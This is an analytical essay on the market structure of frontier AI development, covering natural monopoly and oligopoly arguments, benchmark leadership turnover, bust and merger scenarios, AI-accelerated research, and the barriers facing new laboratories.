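In Shaked and Sutton's theory, the limit on the number of firms depends on customers' tastes and how much their incomes differ. *Natural Oligopoly with an Unlimited Number of Firms* shows that the limit disappears when willingness to pay differs enough, and the number of firms then grows with the market again. AI customers range from students to banks, which is one reason to doubt that price competition alone would limit the market to a handful of developers.

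The theory also holds only if the cost of supplying each unit rises slowly with quality, which may not be true of AI either. A model can often do better by computing for longer on each task, as the gap between Claude Opus 5.5's scores at its highest and lowest settings showed. When customers have to pay for the extra computing, someone who wants an email translated will choose something cheap, while someone with a hard engineering problem will pay for more. Customers then disagree about which model is best for the money, so several developers can sell at a profit.

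Products can also differ without one being better than another. In economic models of such products, Shaked and Sutton explain, a new firm can always find a place between two existing ones, and the number of firms grows without limit as the market expands or fixed costs fall. AI developers have tried to find such places. tmychow found that OpenRouter users in early 2025 favoured a Claude model for programming, a Gemini model for translation and a DeepSeek model for finance. But the typical model stayed among the five most used for only three weeks, which suggests that customers were switching to whichever model was newest and best. tmychow compares AI with trading, where firms protect their specialities with secrecy and long non-compete agreements. California, where many AI developers are based, doesn't enforce such agreements, and staff take ideas with them when they change companies.

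### The argument for a monopoly

Some scholars think the costs of AI leave room for only one developer. According to Goldstein and Salib, the legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that training a model costs a lot but answering another question costs little. The average cost of an answer therefore falls as the model is used more. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two could, and two developers that train similar models pay for training twice.

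Korinek and Vipra add that one general model can edit text, plan a holiday and check computer code. Its developer can therefore spread the cost of the model over hundreds of lines of business, which economists call an economy of scope. This puts a specialist at a disadvantage, because it has to recover the cost of its model from a single line of business. A newcomer also has to pay good researchers extra to leave a leading laboratory, because they want to work where the most computing power is.

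Goldstein and Salib reply that whether a fixed cost is large depends on the size of the market. They compare GPT-5's training cost, perhaps $1 billion, with about $5 billion for running OpenAI's models and more than $13 billion in revenue. By Sutton's formula, a fixed cost of $1 billion and sales of $13 billion leave room for three developers, even if OpenAI's sales were the whole market. This is a good answer to the claim that AI must become a monopoly, but it is compatible with a small oligopoly. Goldstein and Salib admit that the leading companies were operating at a significant loss, which they attribute mostly to heavy investment in research and growth. Research is also a fixed cost, and counting it would lower the number of developers the market has room for.

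A more basic weakness in the monopoly argument is that a market won't necessarily end up with one firm just because one firm could supply it most cheaply. Two developers can duplicate a training run, which is wasteful, and both still make money as long as competition doesn't eliminate their profits. Limited capacity can also make room for a second firm. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a ping-pong ball factory that is already full. If customers want more balls, a second company may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first company could. A developer without spare chips is in much the same position as the full factory's owner.

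Data could still tip the market towards one developer, because a popular model attracts users whose data improve it, which attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra take this loop seriously but say that user data aren't the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a developer that is behind can benefit more from extra data than the leader if each additional batch helps less than the last.

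Goldstein and Salib think the loop has weakened since late 2024, when reinforcement learning became the main way to improve models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from having its answers checked. Developers now need well-designed tasks for their models to practise on, and they can build those without having many users. That removes one advantage of size, but paying engineers to design the tasks adds to the fixed cost.

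### Falling prices and interchangeable models

AI prices have fallen quickly, which seems to contradict the idea that high costs keep developers out. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% within 20 months of GPT-4's release. OpenAI later charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for its o3 model, and in August 2025 it charged $1.25 for GPT-5, a more capable model.

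Training a model of a given ability also gets cheaper over time. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the cost halves every eight months. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, while DeepSeek trained V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million, excluding the research that made it possible. Goldstein and Salib argue that railways wouldn't have been much of a natural monopoly if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months, because a competitor could have built the same line a few years later for far less.

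The comparison works for older models. A cost that halves every eight months falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, but spending at the frontier has risen over the long run by a factor of 3.09 a year. Matching last year's best model keeps getting cheaper, while matching this year's keeps getting more expensive. The low costs of followers a few months behind are weak evidence of how many developers can afford to lead. Whether those followers still belong in the group is a separate question.

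Low prices can even be a sign that there will be fewer developers. A price may fall because computing has become cheaper, which needn't change the profit margin, or because rivals are undercutting one another. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a 2024 summary of Korinek and Vipra's work, describes leading developers that barely covered their variable costs, and compares this to textbook Bertrand competition. At the same time, fixed costs were rising toward billions of dollars. Customers benefit from such a market while it lasts, but developers can't recover the cost of training, so either prices stop falling or some developers leave.

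The other objection is that models are becoming interchangeable, so no developer will be able to charge enough to keep a privileged position. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) treats this as one of two open questions about the market, along with how much capital it will take to build a competitive model. Combining the possible answers gives four scenarios.

| Scenario | Interchangeable models? | Capital needed | Who can compete |
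|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Many companies, as with medicines after their patents expire |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | A few very large producers, as in oil |
| Specialized Frontiers | Not in specialised fields | Low | Different leaders in different fields |
| Big AI | No | High | Big technology companies and well-funded laboratories |

Interchangeable models can therefore come from many developers, as in Generic AI, or from few, as in Brent Crude AI. The oil comparison also helps explain how a market for identical products can keep more than one seller. No oil company can pump enough for the whole world, so none can take every customer by cutting its price slightly. Scarce chips could likewise protect AI developers from losing all their customers to a rival, but abundant chips would remove that protection.

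Only the Big AI scenario combines a small group of developers with healthy profits, and Gahntz considers it the only one that would justify the valuations of the leading laboratories. Investors who buy in at those valuations are betting that models will stay distinct and expensive to build. If models become interchangeable while costs remain high, the group may still be small, but companies with other sources of income will find it easier to stay in. Suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios.

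The number of frontier developers also depends on how much of the market will go to cheap models that are "good enough", which CNAS says nobody knows. Money spent on those models doesn't help pay for frontier development. If they took half of all sales and the fixed cost stayed the same, a market that could have supported seven frontier developers would support four.

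## What would make the group stable

A "stable" group of leading developers can mean that the number of developers stays the same, that the same companies stay in it, or that those companies keep the same order. Each of these implies the ones before it but not the ones after. For example, Boeing and Airbus have had the market for large airliners almost to themselves since 1997, but they have swapped first place more than once. For an agreement to restrain development, membership matters most, because a company that has left the group can't keep its promises and the company that replaces it hasn't promised anything.

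### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. According to Epoch AI, 17 models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", which overstates the turnover because many of the 17 models replaced one from the same company. When GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 in October 2025, for example, the lead stayed with OpenAI.

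By June 2026, the record had passed from one company to another only eight times. The count rises to ten if it includes 5 February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex both beat the old record and Codex finished 0.3 points ahead. These counts depend on small differences in score. In mid-June, ProPakistani reported that Epoch had Claude Fable 5 one point above GPT-5.5 Pro, which would add another change, but Epoch's later table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3. Globaia's count of 12 runs to November.

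OpenAI held the record on all but about 45 of some 640 days from September 2024 to mid-June 2026, going by the release dates in Epoch's data. Google took it twice, for about three weeks each time. So first place was steadier than a median of seven weeks suggests, at least in hindsight and on the scores Epoch now gives those models.

The order lower down changed much more. In April 2025 Meta's best model scored 14 points below OpenAI's o3, released the same month. A year later Meta was only about three points behind the record. xAI's Grok 4 matched o3's score in July 2025, but by April 2026 xAI's newest model was nine points behind the leader. The order also depends on the test. In October Benaich reported Anthropic first on the Artificial Analysis index and Google first on Arena.

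The ranking is therefore unstable, but membership at the very top has been stable, because only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held Epoch's record since GPT-4's release. That history is short and covers only three companies. A group of five to seven would also have to include companies in the places below them, and Meta and xAI have moved in and out of those places.

### What happened in older industries

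Several industries with high fixed costs have gone from many producers to a few. Each row of the table gives the number of companies at the leading edge or with a substantial share of the market.

| Industry | Earlier | Later | Main reason for the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chip fabrication | 26 in the early 2000s | 3 in 2020 | Each generation of factory cost more |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | About 20 in the mid-1990s | 3 by 2013 | Price slumps bankrupted weaker makers |
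| Large airliners | 4 in the 1970s | 2 in 1997 | Too few orders to pay for four ranges of aircraft |

In chip fabrication, the number of manufacturers at the frontier has fallen below three. According to tmychow, only Taiwan's TSMC remains there, with about 67% of the world market. Companies that fell behind didn't necessarily close. GlobalFoundries gave up on the 7-nanometre generation in 2018 but kept making older kinds of chip. An AI developer could similarly stop chasing the frontier and keep selling cheaper models.

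Memory chips are closer to the case of interchangeable models. One maker's chips can replace another's, so a glut pushes the price down for everyone. Germany's Qimonda became insolvent in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012. America's Micron bought Elpida the next year, leaving Micron and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix as the three large producers.

Lockheed stopped making its TriStar airliner in the early 1980s after heavy losses, and Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Airbus survived its early years with money from European governments. The group of large airliner makers has barely changed since 1997, which makes it the best precedent for a stable group, although it has only two members, Boeing and Airbus.

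The market for PC processors shows that two members can last while their shares swing widely. Intel reached 80–90% of the market within ten years of IBM choosing its chips for the original PC. AMD climbed to 25% in the mid-2000s, fell back into irrelevance by 2015, and recovered in the late 2010s. tmychow argues that one good generation of chips wins customers, but the larger company can spread its research costs over more sales. Intel lost that advantage only after a decade of stagnation.

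The economist Steven Klepper based a general account of shakeouts on this advantage. In a shakeout, the number of producers collapses while the market is still growing. The United States had more than 250 carmakers around 1909 and only about ten by the early 1940s. In Klepper's account, research that lowers the cost of each car by $1 is worth $1 million a year to a company that makes a million cars a year and $10,000 to one that makes ten thousand. The larger company therefore does more research, and its costs fall further. Prices fall too. New companies have to start small, so at some point entry stops being profitable, and then the smaller existing companies begin to lose money and leave, even without a crash or a bad product. Survivors tend to be companies that entered early, or with relevant experience, and had time to grow.

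Part of this applies to AI. A method that makes a model 10% cheaper to run is worth far more to OpenAI than to a start-up with a hundred customers. But Klepper's carmakers grew slowly and kept much of the benefit of their own research, whereas an AI developer can expand as fast as it can rent chips, and departing staff take its methods with them. Weak carmakers also had to leave the industry when they ran out of money. Google, Meta and SpaceX can cover a model's losses with money from other businesses, so a shakeout driven by losses might first remove the independent laboratories, including ones with better models. Products also lasted longer in the older industries. An airliner can sell for decades, but a record-setting AI model has usually stayed the best for seven weeks, which gives its developer little time to profit from the lead.

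### A bust

Wheeler's *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) warns that a railroad-style bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The comparison is popular because of the sums involved. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American spending on AI data centres will average 3.63% of national income a year from 2025 to 2032. Railroad building took 2.24% a year between 1870 and 1890. Fat Tail Daily's *Off the Rails* (2026) recounts how railroad companies laid track well ahead of demand, largely with borrowed money. Many failed after the Panic of 1873, leaving track that stronger companies could buy.

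AI developers have made commitments that would be hard to meet in a downturn. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing disclosed some $657 billion in infrastructure deals, according to Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*, an opinion piece. Anthropic can't cancel $498 billion of that even if it never uses the computing capacity. In July *The Warring States Period* put Anthropic's annual revenue at a little over $60 billion, so the fixed commitments were about eight times a year's sales. The payments are presumably spread over many years, and the company has been growing very fast, but it needs that fast growth to make them.

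Not Boring's *Of Miracles and Moats* describes how this could end with Anthropic selling itself to a company such as Amazon or Apple, if competition slows revenue growth just enough that commitments made during the boom force a sale. Price cuts make that more likely. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* reported discounts of as much as 75% in the summer of 2026 and called a price war a bet that the survivors will dominate the market and collect monopoly profits. Fat Tail Daily reported that by late November chip stocks were about 40% below their June peak and Anthropic's shares were below their initial public offering price, although it thought this could be an ordinary correction.

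Such a sale would shrink the group only if the buyer already belonged to it. If Amazon bought Anthropic, the number of frontier developers would stay the same, as it did when SpaceX absorbed xAI. If Google bought it, the number would fall by one. Antitrust law normally makes the second kind of purchase difficult. A merger of two out of five equal developers would raise the concentration index from 2,000 to 2,800, and US authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. But they can make an exception for a failing company that has no other buyer, and a bust would produce such companies.

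The strong companies own parts of the weak ones, which is a good reason to doubt that they would simply buy them up. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, notes that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and that Alphabet, Google's parent, reported about $28.7 billion in similar gains. Cloud companies also count the laboratories' spending on computing as revenue. The failure of one laboratory could therefore hurt the companies that Wheeler expects to absorb the others. They would probably survive, because they would still have profitable businesses in advertising, shopping and software, but they might be less willing to buy another AI developer.

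Mergers can also happen without a bust. Investors in many new laboratories have the right to get their money back first if the company is sold, according to *The Warring States Period*. This makes it tolerable for them to sell to an incumbent, and such a sale removes a possible challenger before it reaches the frontier.

### A lead that feeds on itself

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors. It could end the oligopoly even if every developer had plenty of money, because the developer with the best model would also have the best AI for doing research, which could widen its lead.

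A simple equation gives the condition under which a lead grows:

dA/dt = kAᵖ

A is capability, the left-hand side is how fast it improves, k is a constant, and p is how strongly progress depends on the capability already reached. If p is 1, progress is proportional to capability, so each doubling takes as long as the one before and the ratio between two developers' capabilities stays the same. If p is below 1, the follower closes in. If p is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last and the leader pulls away.

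Suppose p is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months. The next two doublings then take six months and three months. The table compares a leader with a follower that started three months later and is on the same path.

| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 14% |
| 12 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 25% |
| 18 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 50% |
| 21 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

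The follower is three months behind in every row, but how much the leader can do in three months varies. With p equal to 1 and a doubling every 12 months, the same delay would always amount to a 19% gap. For the delay itself to grow, the leader needs a further advantage. *The Warring States Period* suggests that capital and talent could provide one, because they would concentrate at a laboratory once there is credible evidence that its models are improving themselves. Leaked methods would shorten the delay.

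The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It found no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. According to Globaia, the rate rose from about 15 index points a year to about 29. A three-month lead therefore used to equal nearly four points and now equals just over seven.

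That isn't enough to establish that p is above 1. One doubling of the pace could be a single jump, after which progress continues at the new rate. According to Globaia, writers at the publication Scheme make this point and think the lasting speedup might be only 1.2 to 1.5 times if one larger training run explains the jump. The dispute depends partly on models that outsiders can't use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the findings, concedes that the public models alone are compatible with one step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but says the unreleased models rule this out. The index doesn't give p directly either, because its scale is arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 50% more capability than a score of 100.

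Humans also still run the process. METR found that AI mostly assists researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Anthropic's staff reported that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but progress only doubled. Either the staff overestimated how much the model helped or it doesn't speed up much of the work that limits progress, and probably both are true.

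METR studied only Anthropic, which is the larger gap in the evidence about the oligopoly. If OpenAI and Google have sped up by as much, the delay between the three hasn't changed. Adding other laboratories' models to the analysis lowers the speedup to 1.4 times, according to Globaia. METR thinks this figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, since some of its progress would then be catching up. The figure may also be too low, if other companies tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests. Anthropic returned to the top in November, but a few weeks in first place fit the usual turnover as well as they fit a growing lead.

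The forecasters of the AI Futures Project take the growing lead seriously. In its November update, after METR's findings, all six forecasters expected an AI that matches the best human AI researchers to exist in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. If they are right, a forecast of a stable group for the 2030s is of very little use. But they also expect that China could probably steal the training recipe and follow within a few months, so the leader would have a short but very important head start rather than a permanent monopoly.

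### What keeps several developers alive

Know-how also leaks without theft. Researchers change employers, and competitors can train their models on a better model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's coding tool secretly sent back users' time zones to help detect Chinese laboratories doing this, according to *The Warring States Period*. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing what drives the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, rivals could copy at least part of Anthropic's advantage once they knew what it was.

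Followers stay close to the leaders. The best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Another Epoch AI comparison found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Copying may explain why the gap is short, but so could independent discovery and cheaper training. A developer that relies on copying can also keep up indefinitely without taking the lead, and every record-setting model since 2023 came from the United States.

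Business customers have a reason to keep more than one supplier in business. IBM wanted a second source for the processor in its PC, which is how AMD came to make Intel's designs. A ban made Anthropic's Fable models unavailable after their launch, and Anthropic later relaunched them. *The Warring States Period* says this confirmed customers' fears that they could lose access with little notice. A bank that has built its software around one model now has a reason to pay for a connection to another. But tmychow compares consumers' use of chatbots with their use of search engines, where people choose one and stay with it. Demand for alternatives therefore protects a second and third developer if they sell to businesses, but perhaps not if they depend on consumers.

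Investors keep rival developers in business because they don't know which will win. By tmychow's count, the venture firm Sequoia Capital had backed OpenAI, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and four other AI companies by 2025. tmychow thinks this reflects a lack of conviction more than a belief in a profitable oligopoly, but the money pays for training either way. In China, DeepSeek raised over $7 billion and Zhipu $4 billion, according to *The Warring States Period*. But this funding comes from much the same pool of capital, so in a bust, investors who backed seven developers would probably cut their spending on all seven at once.

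Developers also finance their rivals. When older versions of Grok fell behind, SpaceX rented its spare computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and to Alphabet for $920 million a month. SpaceX can spend that income, about $26 billion a year, on training runs to catch up with both companies. The arrangement lasts only while computing is scarce, and the prices are unlikely to hold, according to the essay that reports them.

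Governments may be the most durable source of support, because they can want a national developer for reasons other than profit. European governments, for example, funded Airbus to keep a maker of large airliners in Europe, and it eventually outsold Boeing. China has since backed its own makers of airliners (Comac) and memory chips (CXMT). *The Warring States Period* describes how Chinese AI laboratories have already drawn on "strategic capital", and predicts that they will rely more on sales to governments and to countries without access to American models. However, state support can also reduce the number of independent developers, because a government that considers AI too powerful for private hands could nationalise them. OpenAI has proposed giving the US government 5% of its shares. Support may also have to be sustained at a faster pace in AI than in aviation. Airbus took about three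 decades to overtake Boeing, but for most of that time it was selling aircraft that would still be in service twenty years later. A national AI developer would have to pay for a new model every few months just to avoid falling further behind.

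## Whether new developers can still reach the frontier

Governments and investors can keep an existing developer going, but under premise 3 of the claim, outsiders cannot catch up. Whether that is true depends on what counts as catching up. It could mean matching the best model of a year ago, staying a few months behind the current best, or setting a new record.

Matching last year's frontier is now common. The research firm RedMonk treats the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2025 as a standard for "good enough", and @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reports RedMonk's view that open-weight models reached that level between April and July 2026. A few newcomers have also stayed within months of the leader, but none that started after 2021 has clearly set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra drew level with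 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at the top in November, so the latest challenger came from an established developer.

Anthropic, which started in 2021 and first took the lead about three years later, is the newest developer to have held the record. The lack of a newer record-holder is weaker evidence that new developers can't reach the frontier than it looks, because those that started in 2023 only reached the same age in 2026, and later ones have had less time.

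### The developers of 2023

Elon Musk's xAI came closest to setting a record. It started in March 2023, raised about $12 billion from investors in 2024, and released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI scores Grok 4 at 147.4, with a plausible range of 144 to 154, and OpenAI's o3 at 147.3. Grok 4 may have been the best model in the world for the four weeks before GPT-5 came out, but a 0.1-point lead is weak evidence when the plausible range is ten points wide. By April 2026, xAI was well behind again.

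DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, also dates from 2023. Its R1 model made it famous in January 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models such as R1 lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. R1 was 130 days behind on release. DeepSeek has since slipped to about ten months behind in Epoch's June table, but The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America’s Most Powerful Open-Weight AI* reported that the company was close to raising $12 billion.

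Moonshot, a Chinese company of the same age, has instead been catching up. Its Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier on release in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka gives no smaller gap for any other release.

Mistral and Xiaomi have weaker results. Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model in the same week that Moonshot published Kimi's, and PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* put both level with the leaders. The evidence was narrow, because the model that beat GPT-6 Astra was Kimi, and the test covered financial research. Kimi still led all open-weight models in Raschka's comparison on 3 December, so Mistral Large 4 was at least three months behind if the comparison included it. Xiaomi released its first MiMo model, a small one, in April 2025, and its open-weight models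 were still far behind in Artificial Analysis's October 2026 results.

Meta was already an established developer, but it had to catch up as a newcomer would. After Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark matched a score that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached two months earlier. Amazon has so far gotten less for its money. Its Ergo model, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind the frontier when it was released.

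### The laboratories that started later

Since 2024, investors have put billions into laboratories led by people who had already built frontier models elsewhere. Two former Google DeepMind researchers started Reflection AI in 2024, and it raised $2 billion the next year. CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models* reported the debut of Reflection's first model, Beam, on 5 October 2026. Reflection claims that Beam is competitive with Zhipu's GLM-5.2. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which came out in March. If Reflection's comparison is fair, Beam was about seven months behind GPT-5.4.

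Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, announced its first model on 15 July in *Inkling* (2026). The company trained the model from scratch and admitted that it was "not the strongest overall model available today", as The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* reported. Investors don't seem to mind, since The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put the company's valuation at $40 billion or more.

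Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is harder to place relative to the frontier because it has no published scores. Nvidia invested in July 2026, and the two companies said SSI's computing power would grow tenfold within a year, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that SSI had raised $7 billion in total, about $5 billion of it from Nvidia. It also cited an investor's prediction that SSI's first model was days away.

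A first model about half a year behind the frontier is a reasonable start. By comparison, xAI's first Grok, in November 2023, was roughly as good as GPT-3.5, which was then about a year old.

### Inflection and Adept

Two earlier start-ups gave up trying to reach the frontier. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and in March 2024 it released a model it described as close to GPT-4, which was then a year old. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Adept had raised about $415 million to build AI that operates ordinary software. In June 2024, Amazon hired its chief executive and several colleagues. Adept said its original plan would have required a lot of attention to raising money for models.

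Inflection's case matters more because its model, by the company's own account, roughly matched the previous year's frontier but still didn't earn enough to pay for the next attempt. Each deal also gave an incumbent the start-up's best people without a formal merger.

### What stands in the way

**Chips and memory.** For American newcomers, the obstacle to getting chips is mostly price. SSI's entire $7 billion would buy between a sixth and a fifth of a 2026 frontier training system, at the $35–45 billion estimated earlier. Newcomers therefore rent computing power or persuade a chip maker to invest in them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026) describes billion-dollar computing deals between Reflection and both SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius. Thinking Machines agreed with Nvidia in March to deploy a gigawatt of its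 new Vera Rubin chips, and SSI is getting access to the same platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Nvidia benefits from having more customers, and Globes expects SSI to spend Nvidia's investment on Nvidia chips.

Chinese developers are also limited by the kind of chips they can get. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* explains that a large model generates text quickly only if it fits into one or a few groups of chips, with each group linked closely enough to act as a single chip. Nvidia's H100s came in groups of eight, and its later systems link 72. Developers can't make up for small groups by buying more of them. Speed matters more now that developers train models by having them work through long problems. In 2025, China couldn't make enough of its own processors or high-bandwidth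 memory to escape this constraint.

**Power and construction time.** In 2024 xAI set up 100,000 H100s in a former appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days, according to Nvidia. Those chips could still be cooled with air. The forum post estimated that a liquid-cooled, one-gigawatt system in 2026 would take at least nine months to build and another two or three to fill with chips. A newcomer that orders enough computing power for today's frontier will therefore be about a year behind when the building opens, as Meta was in April 2025. Renting avoids the wait, but Reflection rents from SpaceX, which is also a competitor.

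**Staff.** Finding a few excellent researchers seems easier than keeping them. SSI had about 20 employees in early 2025, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, and has a little over 50 now. Thinking Machines lost two co-founders to OpenAI in January 2026, although it has since grown to about 200 people. These laboratories are hurt when researchers leave for other employers, but they could form only because their founders were free to do the same.

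**Data from users** looks like the weakest barrier to new developers. DeepSeek got within about four months of the leaders before it had many users. Users' experience matters more for keeping customers than for reaching the frontier.

**The best models for internal research.** Leading laboratories can use their models before anyone else. Raschka notes that these laboratories may have reached their published scores earlier in private, and OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS. A newcomer has to do its research with whatever the leaders choose to sell, under terms that forbid using it to build a competing model. If AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, as METR found, a newcomer with only public models gets just part of that gain. This barrier hardly existed in 2023, but it is the one most likely to grow, because each better model is more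 useful to its owner's researchers.

### Ways round the barriers

Ideas are hard to keep secret. OpenAI hid most of the reasoning of o1, its first model trained to think at length before answering, but DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, 130 days after o1's preview version came out. DeepSeek then published its method, which helped other developers. Developers are now sharing less, however. Meta published its Llama models but kept Muse Spark closed, and RedMonk found that developers are waiting longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons rather than safety checks.

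Training on another model's answers is a more direct shortcut. Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce some of Inkling's early training data, and said its next model would rely on its own. In July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's release, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were copying models improperly, and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. @IT reports that 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models by the end of that week. Developers who object to the copying usually say it breaks their terms of service, because it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights. A model trained this way mostly learns what its teacher can already do, so copying is more useful for staying a few months behind the leaders than for taking the lead.

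More efficient algorithms also help, but estimates of their effect vary widely. Epoch AI researchers found that the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, which means it falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the yearly factor was about four, whereas his team had put it at about 1.7 in 2020. At the Epoch researchers' rates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match today's frontier in 17 to 47 months.

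Real followers have been much faster. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2 used about a sixteenth of GPT-5's training compute, and it came within 3.5 points of GPT-5's score four months later. At the middle rate, four months of algorithmic progress would reduce the compute needed by about 30%, but DeepSeek used about 94% less. Either Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is far too high, or DeepSeek benefited from something other than the general improvement in algorithms. Distillation is an obvious candidate, and another is that the tests miss some of the difference between the models.

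State support is small compared with the cost of reaching the frontier. According to RedMonk, a Chinese state fund of about $8 billion backs Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, but this would pay for less than a quarter of one frontier training system of 2026. The American government has helped Reflection find a customer, rather than chips, by brokering a deal for Reflection to help South Korea build a national AI system.

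The boldest way for a new developer to reach the frontier is to change the technical approach. JNS relays a report that Sutskever told associates he had found a "different mountain to climb". His company, SSI, says it works on neglected aspects of how the human brain functions, and Globes reports speculation that its model can update its own parameters while reading. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. A reply to the June 2025 forum post points out that even if the method works, it could leak or others could rediscover it, and rivals with more chips could build a better version while SSI was still building its data centre. A new approach may be a newcomer's best chance of setting a record, though probably not of holding it for long.

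### What the open-weight lag measures

People often measure how open the frontier is to newcomers by how far open-weight models lag behind it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a May 2026 estimate that the best of these models had trailed the frontier by four months, or 8 points, since January. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI was three months, or 7 points.

The gaps in months and in points don't match well. At 14 points a year, 8 points is almost seven months of progress, and Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The figures can differ because leaders improve in jumps, and because the time lag measures how long ago a leader was where the follower is now. The follower might need much longer than that to reach the leader's current level. In yaroslavvb's example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an older version of the Artificial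 Analysis index, 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that score, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by Raschka's count and 31 points below Fable 5.2. Amazon's Ergo was another 84 days behind but only 14 points below Kimi.

The lag also depends on the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for cyber skills, and an Epoch test of reasoning about furniture assembly puts it at about seven. *How far behind are open models?*, an essay by people who run their own benchmark, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because people who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a badly configured copy may score lower than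 the original.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag may come partly from familiarity with older tests. Raschka's comparison puts it level with Claude Fable 5.1, which came out at about the same time as GPT-6 Astra. But Artificial Analysis redesigned version 5 of its index so that developers couldn't train on most of the test, and on that version Kimi scored 11 points below Astra.

Benchmark lags don't measure commercial usefulness either. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. By that standard, open models have gained more than the steady lag suggests.

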